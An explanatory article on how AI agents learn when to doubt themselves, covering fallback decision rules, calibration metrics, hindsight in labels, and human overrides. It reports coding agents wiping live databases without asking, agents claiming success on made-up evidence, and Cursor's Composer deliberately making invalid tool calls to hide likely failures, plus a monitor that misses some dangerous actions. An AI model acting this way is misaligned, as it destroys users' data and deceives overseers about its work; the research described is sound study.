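# How AI agents are taught when to doubt themselves: sources of the training signal and their biases

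## What it means for an agent to doubt itself, and what could teach it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, such as editing code, using websites or moving a robot arm. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the task and the results so far and produces the next action. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first step to the final outcome. Some mistakes in a run are hard to undo, so developers want agents to do something safer when they are likely to be wrong. This requires a doubt signal and a fallback. The doubt signal is whatever the agent produces to show that it may be wrong, such as a stated confidence of 70% or a request for help. The fallback is the safe action it takes instead of the risky one, which can be asking, abstaining, reverting or handing over.

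Suppose a coding agent has to add a column to a company's customer database. It has written a command that needs the address of a disposable copy of the database, which will be wiped and rebuilt to work out the change. The agent has found an address in a settings file, but it could belong to either the disposable copy or the live database. If it belongs to the live database, running the command will erase the customer records. The agent can run the command or ask the developer which database the address belongs to.

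This resembles a real case from July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, a developer reported that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 entered the live database's address where the disposable database's belonged, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. Prisma, the company behind the tool, says the tool wipes whatever database is listed as disposable at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation.

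Three months earlier another coding agent had erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Farrant (2026) reported in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes what the agent wrote afterwards: "I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". Both fallbacks are sensible, but the agent named them after the data was gone, and a doubt signal has to come before the command to be useful.

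Training can probably improve such signals. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when a database query or a software task leaves something unclear. Agents rewarded for well-placed questions got better at asking for help on unseen tasks, and those trained only on database queries also got better at it on software tasks. But such a reward requires a list of the questions worth asking, which ordinary work doesn't provide.

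### When doubting pays

Suppose a success is worth 1, an error is worth 0, and the fallback is worth *c*, somewhere in between. Asking the developer beats wiping the data, but it is worse than getting the job done unaided. Let *p* be the chance that the command succeeds. Acting then earns, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and the fallback earns *c*. So the agent should act only if *p* > *c*.

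Say *p* = 0.6. If the developer is asleep and the job would have to wait until morning, the fallback might be worth *c* = 0.4. Acting is worth more, 0.6 on average, so the agent should run the command. If the developer is at the keyboard and answers within a minute, *c* might be 0.8, and the agent should ask, because acting would give up 0.2 on average. The command and its chance of success are the same in both cases, so whether a 60% chance is high enough to act on depends on what the alternative is worth.

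Any three values can be converted to this scale, where an error is worth 0, even if the error is deleting a company's records. If success is worth *S*, error *E* and the fallback *F*, then *c* = (*F* − *E*) / (*S* − *E*). For example, suppose the update saves one hour of work, asking first reduces that to 0.8 hours, and an error loses 30 hours, roughly the length of the PocketOS outage. Then *c* = 30.8 / 31, or about 0.994, so the agent should run the command only if it fails less than about once in 155 times. If falling back earns nothing, the same as an error, then *c* = 0 and the agent should always act, which is why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing.

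The idea is much older than language models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces it to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Such a classifier scores each input, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

### Calibration and discrimination

The rule requires a value for *p*, and the agent's stated confidence is the obvious candidate. But stated confidence can be poor in calibration, discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds at 70% of the things it gives 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures, with successes getting higher confidence.

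Here are ten runs of the database agent, six of which succeeded. Column A shows the agent's own confidence in each run. Column B shows the confidence of an agent that always states the base rate, which is how often runs succeed overall. Column C shows the numbers from column A, corrected to match the success rates in these same runs.

| Run | Outcome | A: own confidence | B: always the base rate | C: A after correction |
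|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | failure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | failure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | failure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | failure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration as the average gap between stated confidence and success rate. Runs are sorted into bins by stated confidence (commonly ten equal bins), and each bin's gap is weighted by its number of runs. In column A, four of the five runs at 0.9 succeeded, so the gap is 0.1. Two of the five at 0.8 succeeded, so the gap is 0.4. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.

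The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Column A scores (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.285. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. It combines calibration and discrimination in one number.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. In column A, the success has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

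| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Total earned over ten runs if *c* = 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Column B is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its agent can't tell one run from another. It still beats column A on both ECE and the Brier score. A constant forecast at base rate *b* always gets a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On new runs, column B's ECE would be near zero rather than exactly zero. With a fallback worth 0.5, agents A and B both act on all ten runs and earn 6. Agent C acts only on the five runs at 0.8, succeeds on four of them, and takes the fallback on the other five, for a total of 6.5.

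C has the same AUROC as A because correcting the numbers didn't change their order. Rabanser and Papernot show that this kind of recalibration, which stretches or squeezes the scale, rarely changes the ranking and so does little to help an agent choose which cases to hand over. Agent A could have earned the same 6.5 by acting only when its confidence was above 0.85. Recalibration helps an agent find the right cut-off, but how much the agent can earn by using it depends on the ranking.

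Agents have had trouble with both properties. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had frontier models from early 2026 judge code changes written by the same model on 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its changes an average 73% probability of working, but only 35% worked. Its AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes chance. Recalibration easily makes this agent look well calibrated, cutting its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the result is close to column B. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on five agent benchmarks, with ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Both papers predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

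Training can also teach an agent mostly the base rate of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state its chance of eventual success at every step of household tasks in a text game. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. But average confidence also fell, from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. The trained versions had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, while always answering 0.057 would have scored 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of the drop in ECE to the base rate and uses AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, to check whether the model learned anything more. Training raised AUROC over the first three steps of a run from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, so the model also learned to separate them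 somewhat better.

How well an agent ranks its answers by confidence affects how much human review it needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer audit questions about patients' records and send low-confidence answers to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%.

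### The branch nobody saw

So far we have treated *c* as a known number. In practice, the fallback's outcome is also uncertain. At each decision, we would like to know whether doubting would have led to a better outcome than acting, but any record of a run contains only the branch the agent took.

In the database example, suppose the agent runs the command and the data is lost. It should have asked only if the developer would have spotted the wrong address, and the developer may be the person who put it in the settings file. Suppose instead that the agent asks, the developer approves, and the update works. The question looks like a waste of time, though perhaps it led the developer to take a backup first. If agents ask mainly when they are unsure, the outcomes of acting without asking are also missing for those cases, which are the ones of interest (the selective labels problem).

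Falling back whenever failure looks likely can make an agent less successful, even when the predictions are accurate. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic, a small model that reads a run in progress and predicts whether it will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but on questions that require combining several documents, undoing actions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38%.

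Their explanation is simple bookkeeping. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

and intervention helps only if *f* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a pilot on household tasks with Qwen-3-8B, *f* was about 0.89, *r* about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56. The threshold is 0.82, so intervention should help a little, and it did. An agent that fails half the time would lose from the same treatment. These are open models, and a retry is a cruder fallback than a question to a person, so the rates won't carry over to the database agent. The gap between "this will fail" and "stepping in will help" does carry over, and to measure it Vasudev and colleagues had to run the tasks both with and without the critic.

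Rerunning an episode in a simulator with a different decision is about as close as anyone gets to the wanted label. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) does this for a robot moving among simulated pedestrians. It replays a recorded episode with one intervention removed and everything else in the simulation repeated exactly. The intervention is labelled needed if the robot does worse without it, either by failing after a recorded success or by reaching its goal much later than it did in the recording. It is unnecessary if the robot takes about as long as before, and harmful if the robot arrives much earlier or succeeds after a recorded failure. If both versions fail, the label is "unclear".

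In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did the same for agents that use software tools. At each of 1,036 decision points in a simulated environment, they copied the state and forced a different option in each copy, covering every option available: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. The agent (Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B) then finished the task from each copy by itself, which gave 3,115 outcomes scored for success, cost and serious errors.

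Even then the labels were unreliable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 shared decision points. This is partly because one try of an option is a poor estimate of its average result. Suppose running the command earns 1 when it works, which is 90% of the time, and 0 when it fails, while asking always earns 0.95. Asking is better on average, but if each is tried once, acting will look better 90% of the time. So the agent needs to know how both branches turn out on average, which it can't learn from seeing the other branch once.

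The labels also cover only one intervention, after which the agent carries on as usual. Liu and colleagues trained a controller on these labels. It lowered the agent's benchmark score by 0.071 when it kept intervening, but raised the score by 0.034 when it gave back control after repeating the same choice three times. Serious errors increased even in the version that raised the score.

Some partial methods take less work. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) values a question by deleting the question and the reply from the history and measuring how much worse a second model then predicts the right answer. This gives no signal for runs in which the agent never asked. Chatrath and colleagues can test any confidence threshold on saved runs, because their agents finish the audit before anyone decides whether to review it, but they still have to measure or assume how well the reviewers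 do. Saved runs are no longer enough when a fallback interrupts the run, as a question about the database would.

### Four substitutes for the missing label

Developers cannot test an agent's destructive actions on copies of a live company, so they train doubt on the labels they can get. Hathidara's method labels every step with the final outcome of its run. Other labels come from overrides, where a person stops, corrects or replaces an agent's action, or from injected faults, which are errors a tester deliberately adds to a run. *SynAct* (2026) runs the same task eight times and looks for states where the agent's choices differ and lead to different outcomes, so it needs no correct answers.

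| Source | The label | What it really measures | How it can mislead in the database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs and incident logs | The run succeeded or failed | A realised outcome | The network drops during a sound update, and the agent learns to doubt sound updates |
| Human overrides | A person stepped in, or didn't | An observer's disagreement | The developer cancels a harmless command that looks alarming and lets the wrong address through |
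| Simulated faults | A tester planted an error here | The fault designer's idea of failure | The tester plants misspelled column names and never thinks of swapped addresses |
| The model's agreement with itself | Repeated answers match or differ | The stability of the model's own answers | The agent picks the same wrong address all eight times |

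## Learning doubt from recorded runs and incident logs

The obvious way to teach an agent when it is likely to fail is to train it on its past runs. A developer collects a few thousand runs, labels each as a success or a failure, and gives every step the label of its run. Each step becomes a training example, from which the agent learns to predict the label using everything it had seen by that point. After enough examples, a database agent halfway through an update should be able to estimate reasonably well how likely the update is to work.

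Marking runs as successes or failures is easy when a program can check the result, as software tests do. Asking the agent whether it succeeded is less reliable. *Failure as a Process* (Xiangxin Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that in 26% of them the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence.

### Correct steps and successful runs

A developer could instead label each step as correct or incorrect. This works well in mathematics, where a line of a proof is right or wrong whatever comes after it. According to research summarised in *trajectory-judge* (2026), feedback on each step of a solution trains better checkers than feedback on the final answer alone.

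Hathidara argues that a long agent task usually has many routes to the goal, so several actions may be right at any step and only the outcome gives a clear label. Xiangxin Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so an agent trained to ask for help at every error would often interrupt work that was going to succeed anyway.

The outcome label has the opposite fault. Suppose the database agent reads the settings file, correctly works out which column to add, and then pastes in the wrong address. All three steps are labelled "failure", although the first two were fine. The labels are defensible as estimates of the run's chance of success, because if runs that start this way usually fail, low confidence at the first step is accurate, and over many runs the labels average out to the true chance. They are misleading when someone uses them to judge whether a particular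 step was correct.

### Rewarding confidence by the outcome

Hathidara's training method, mentioned in the previous section, uses the outcome label. Let *q* be the agent's stated confidence at a step, as a number between 0 and 1, and let *Y* be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward for the step's confidence is

1 − (*q* − *Y*)²

which is the Brier score turned upside down, so that higher is better. An agent that says 90% in a run that fails gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for that step. If it had said 20%, it would have got 0.96.

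Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. Offline training used recordings of the untrained agent, one run per game, and also rewarded the model for reproducing the recorded action. In online training, the agent attempted each task six times, and the labels came from the results of those attempts.

The tests used three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives AUROC after offline training, counting every step. Its last two columns test how much of the result comes from the step number and the length of the agent's output.

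| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence with those two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Before training, the agent's confidence barely predicted which steps would succeed. Afterwards, in all three environments, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step. The WebShop figures are the least reliable, because the test data contained only 18 to 23 successes. The reward formula seemed to matter little. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.56.

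Calibration also improved. On a separate set of test runs, a version of the agent rewarded for ranking its steps correctly reduced ECE from 0.586 to 0.100 on TextWorld and from 0.452 to 0.185 on WebShop. On ALFWorld, online training produced the drop in ECE described earlier, much of which came from the agent learning that success is rare.

The first three steps of each ALFWorld run are a fairer test, because about 20% of those steps belong to successful runs. Always answering 0.201 on these steps would give a Brier score of 0.161. The untrained agent scored 0.229, and the trained versions scored 0.137 to 0.157, which is slightly better than the constant answer.

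An agent can also learn the wrong base rate from recorded data. Only 7.2% of the recorded WebShop steps came from successful runs, and Hathidara discarded failures until the share was 35%. This gives the model more successes to learn from in each batch. But a proper scoring rule rewards predictions that match the probabilities in the training data, so an agent trained on the filtered data will tend to be overconfident when success is as rare as it was in the original data. It may still rank steps as well as before.

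### What the confidence had picked up

The fourth column of the table weakens the case for the method, because a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld. This is probably because failing agents keep going. In the online ALFWorld tests, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but those attempts made up only 5.7% of all steps, so a failed attempt was on average about four times as long as a successful one. By step 25, failure is a safe guess, but the prediction comes too late to be of much use.

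After Hathidara statistically removed what step number and length could predict, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence fell to about chance. An agent that relies on length may also be misled in other kinds of work. Xiangxin Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the link between length and failure reversed after the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

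Differences in task difficulty can raise AUROC even when an agent can't tell its good attempts at a task from its bad ones. Suppose a database agent attempts an easy update six times and succeeds five times, then attempts a hard one six times and succeeds once. Throughout each attempt, it reports 80% confidence on the easy update and 20% on the hard one. Comparing each of the six successes with each of the six failures gives 36 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 25, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 1. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 30 / 36 = 0.83. Within either task, successes and failures have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

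Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, this within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after, depending on the reward. None of the four rewards met the target Hathidara had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The agent did learn to recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. With random sampling turned off, the untrained agent had answered exactly 50% at this step on all 64 tasks that Hathidara tried.

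In TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Hathidara could not attribute the early gain to the confidence reward. Over the first three steps, the trained agent scored 0.506 and a control agent that had only learned to write its confidence in the right format scored 0.517, both close to chance.

For the database agent, this kind of training would probably help it decide, before it starts, which updates to hand to the developer. There is much less reason to think it would help the agent notice, midway through an update, that it has picked up the wrong address. These results come from a small model, and the training may help larger ones more. In Hathidara's one larger test, on a 14-billion-parameter version, overall AUROC rose by 0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero.

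### Finding the step that went wrong

To learn when to stop, an agent needs labels that differ between the steps of a run. Working out which step caused a failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs get longer. For example, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's May 2026 post about the coding model in its editor, says that one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the run's reward.

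*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Jiangrui Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16.

The figures come from *Failure as a Process*, whose lead author is a different Zhao, Xiangxin Zhao. The study used runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels. The median failed run had 27 steps.

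Within each run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap at all. The gap of about five steps between the two medians therefore overstates how long there usually is to intervene. However, "unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never recovered. Nobody tried to rescue those runs, so some of them might have been saved.

In one of the runs, an agent built on GPT-5 had to put a website into a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built the entire site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the repository. A label based on visible errors would mark step 23, and a label based on the outcome would apply equally to every step. An annotator would have to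 read the run to the end to know to mark step 2.

A label on a step is useful for training only if the agent could have noticed a problem at that step. Xiangxin Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asking whether the run was already unrecoverable. The model flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Including later warnings, it caught 18% of failures when it had only the task's name and 29% when it also had the main requirements. Stronger models may do better, but many of these errors seem hard to detect without knowing what happens next.

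### A teacher that sees the future

Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues tried to use hindsight to train a monitor, HiSentinel, that would not need hindsight after training. HiSentinel reads each action a coding agent proposes before the action runs, then allows it, sends it back with advice, or pauses the agent and asks a person a question.

The training data, SWE-Intervene, consists of 6,923 decision points from recorded coding runs. GPT-5.5 labelled each point using human-written guidelines and could see the rest of the run. It judged whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to finish the task than leaving it alone, so an error the agent was already fixing counted as "allow". Extra examples of pausing came from real sessions in which a coding agent had asked its user a question. The researchers deleted the question and answer so that the monitor would have to infer that a question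 was due.

People then audited the 2,252 points labeled for intervention and rejected 570 (25.3%). Most rejected labels involved mistakes the agent could recover from or was already handling, or pauses that came too early. The audit focused on proposed interventions, so GPT-5.5's incorrect "allow" labels are more likely to remain in the data.

The teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, sees what happened before and after the proposed action and estimates whether stepping in was warranted. The student model, which has only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, sees just the past and the proposed action. It learns from the labels, and also from the teacher's probabilities in cases where the teacher was right and seeing the future had raised the teacher's confidence in that answer.

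The two students had macro-F1 scores of 80.0 and 81.8 out of 100 on held-out decision points from the same dataset. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that were justified with the share of necessary alarms it raised, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the three possible decisions. The students did far worse on RootSE, an outside benchmark where the task is to find the earliest decisive error in a failed coding run. They identified the exact step in 9.8% of runs and came within one step in about 16%.

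These two results use different measures, so the drop from 80 to 10 doesn't show how badly the skill transfers. Sorting a preselected moment into one of three classes is much easier than picking one step out of a long run. Without this training, the same small models never scored above 3.9% on RootSE with any of the five methods tested. The higher score also partly reflects agreement with GPT-5.5, which helped label both the training and the test data.

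Giving the teacher access to what happened later seemed to help. Without that access, the larger student's score fell from 81.8 to 77.2, close to the 76.4 it scored with no teacher. Every version still learned from labels that GPT-5.5 had written with hindsight.

Agents also solved more software tasks when the larger student monitored them. Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 instead of 15, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 33 instead of 30. These totals are noisy, though. Qwen3-Coder's fell from 22 to 18 when the researchers changed only how the monitor reused text it had already processed, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of three tasks is weak evidence that the monitor helped it.

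Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues state that their labels are judgements made in hindsight. Each recorded run contains only one continuation, so the labels depend on GPT-5.5's estimate of how the run would have gone if someone had stepped in.

Cursor used a related method to train Composer 2.5. When a run contained a specific mistake, such as a call to a nonexistent tool, the company inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of available tools. The model with the hint served as the teacher, and training moved the model without the hint towards the teacher's choices for that turn only. Someone or something must first find the mistake, which is easy when it produces an error message but harder when it doesn't, as when an agent uses a valid address for the wrong database.

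### What an incident report adds

A success-or-failure label doesn't record how much damage a run did or why, but an incident report can. Wiping a scratch database and wiping the customer records both count as failures, though the second calls for much more caution. In the decision rule from the previous section, a worse error lowers *E*, so the agent needs a higher chance of success before it should act.

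It can also supply the causes of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these into system factors (such as training data and standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). In the database example, the agent's standing instructions might discourage questions, the settings file might not say which database the address belongs to, and the agent might assume that it belongs to the disposable copy. A developer who knew all this might relabel the settings file instead of changing the agent's confidence.

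Investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools to test such explanations. Public incident databases seldom have these. Reporting is voluntary, and Ezell and colleagues note that the databases usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. This limits their use for training, because a training example must include the information the agent had just before the bad command, and a news story about a deleted database rarely includes it.

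Incident collections are also a poor guide to how often agents fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 incidents and labelled each by its mechanism, its outcome and the agent's role. Real harm occurred in 81 of the 336 cases where a generative AI agent had acted, or 24%. They warn that this share reflects how they built the collection, which includes many demonstrations by security researchers, and is weak evidence of the risk in actual use. An agent that learned its base rate from this catalogue would expect about a quarter of its actions to end in harm. The catalogue also omits unreported incidents.

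### How hindsight gets into the data

People who write incident reports already know the outcome, and this knowledge distorts judgement. Fischhoff showed in 1975 that an outcome seems more predictable once people know it, and Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge a decision by its result even when the result was due to luck. In training data for agents, hindsight can affect either the input or the label.

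Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used hospital records to measure the effect of hindsight in the input. Tests of diagnostic agents often describe the patient in text written after the diagnosis was known. The researchers gave four small open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 50. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given a reconstruction of what staff knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% when given summaries of the kind used in benchmarks, and 45.3% when given histories from the discharge notes.

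Deleting the names of diagnoses from the text left the gap as wide as before, because the clues were in which symptoms the writer mentioned and how they were worded. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since the reconstruction lacked what the patient told the doctor at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The same problem could easily arise with agents. Someone who begins a report with "the agent found an unlabelled address in the settings file" has already picked out the one detail that mattered from hundreds of lines of log. A model that learns from such reports may seem good at predicting failure but miss it in a raw log. The remedy is to build each example from the original log, cut off at the moment of the decision, as Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues did for their student model.

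Hiding the end of a run from the model doesn't remove hindsight from a label written by someone who read the whole run. Xiangxin Zhao and colleagues concluded that in 58% of failed runs the agent already had the information it needed to avoid its decisive error. Their annotators had read each run to the end, so some of that information may have seemed important only because they knew what happened next.

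Hindsight can also lead a model to draw a lesson from a failure that was only bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 recent models, using 256 simulated tasks that each offered a choice of two tools. One tool had a long record of succeeding 80% to 93% of the time, and the other succeeded 50% to 70%. In the key condition, the agent had used the better tool and it had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model was then given the lesson, the full record and the latest result, and chose a tool for the next run.

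The models switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson, and in 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect, so the bias was towards doubting good decisions. Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some of this switching may have been reasonable, since a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. In half of the tasks, the record included an explicit note that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was about four percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18 in the other half.

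Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Asking the writer to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand cut switching to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, cut it to 3.1%. These lessons went into the agents' memory and did not change the models, but developers who train models on written post-mortems could have the same problem.

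### Company logs as test and training data

At least two companies have described turning their own logs into data for agents. Anthropic keeps an internal record of times its coding agent, Claude Code, did something the user hadn't intended, including trying to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a monitor that approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. To test the monitor, the company collected 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

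The monitor let through 17% of the dangerous actions in the set. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because, for each example, the agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must catch and label it. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

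Cursor goes further and trains on its logs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues from the same month, describes turning users' reactions to the Composer model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Most of the feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so a mistake discovered a week later may be counted as a success.

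The company also at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Because those runs were never penalized, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The model must have had some ability to tell which tasks those were, and the training taught it to use that ability to hide its failures. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

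## Learning doubt from human overrides

Company logs also record human overrides, which are attractive as training labels because each one takes a person only a moment and points to a particular step. But people override agents for many reasons besides error, and they leave many errors uncorrected.

### Why an override is evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot that serves a person gains by letting that person stop it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. It tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action would be.

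In the earlier database example, suppose the update is worth 10 to the developer if the address is right, wiping the live database is worth −50, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent thinks the address is 90% likely to be right, so running the command without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the agent asks first, and the developer always knows which database the address belongs to, the command runs only when the address is right. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

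Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, asking is never worse for the agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Their model does not count the time the person spends answering.

The conclusion weakens when the person makes mistakes. Let *b* be the share of bad commands the developer stops and *g* the share of good commands the developer stops. Asking is now worth

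9 × (1 − *g*) − 5 × (1 − *b*)

which beats acting alone only if 5*b* > 9*g*.

| Developer | Bad commands stopped | Good commands stopped | Average value of asking | Chance that a stopped command was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 9.0 | 100% |
| Usually right | 80% | 5% | 7.55 | 64% |
| Alarmed by most commands | 100% | 60% | 3.6 | 16% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 10% |

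The alarmed developer catches every bad command but blocks so many good ones that the agent would do better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that a robot also has less incentive to defer when it is too sure of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

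Only the last column matters for training. When the coin-flipper stops a command, the chance that the command was bad stays at 10%. An override is evidence of error only to the extent that the person is more likely to stop a bad action than a good one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 10, the developer would stop 27% of the good updates but let through fewer than 1% of the wipes. But someone who has stopped reading the prompts approves a disaster as readily as a routine command. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

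### Predicting when a person will step in

To train on overrides, a developer logs what the agent had seen at each step, the action it proposed and whether a person stepped in. The developer then trains a model to predict the intervention from the first two. In later runs, the agent pauses to ask whenever the model predicts an intervention.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied human overrides by having 20 people each do 20 web tasks alongside a GPT-4o agent. The researchers set half the tasks and the users chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and users could pause it or take over at any time. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs, with 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by users.

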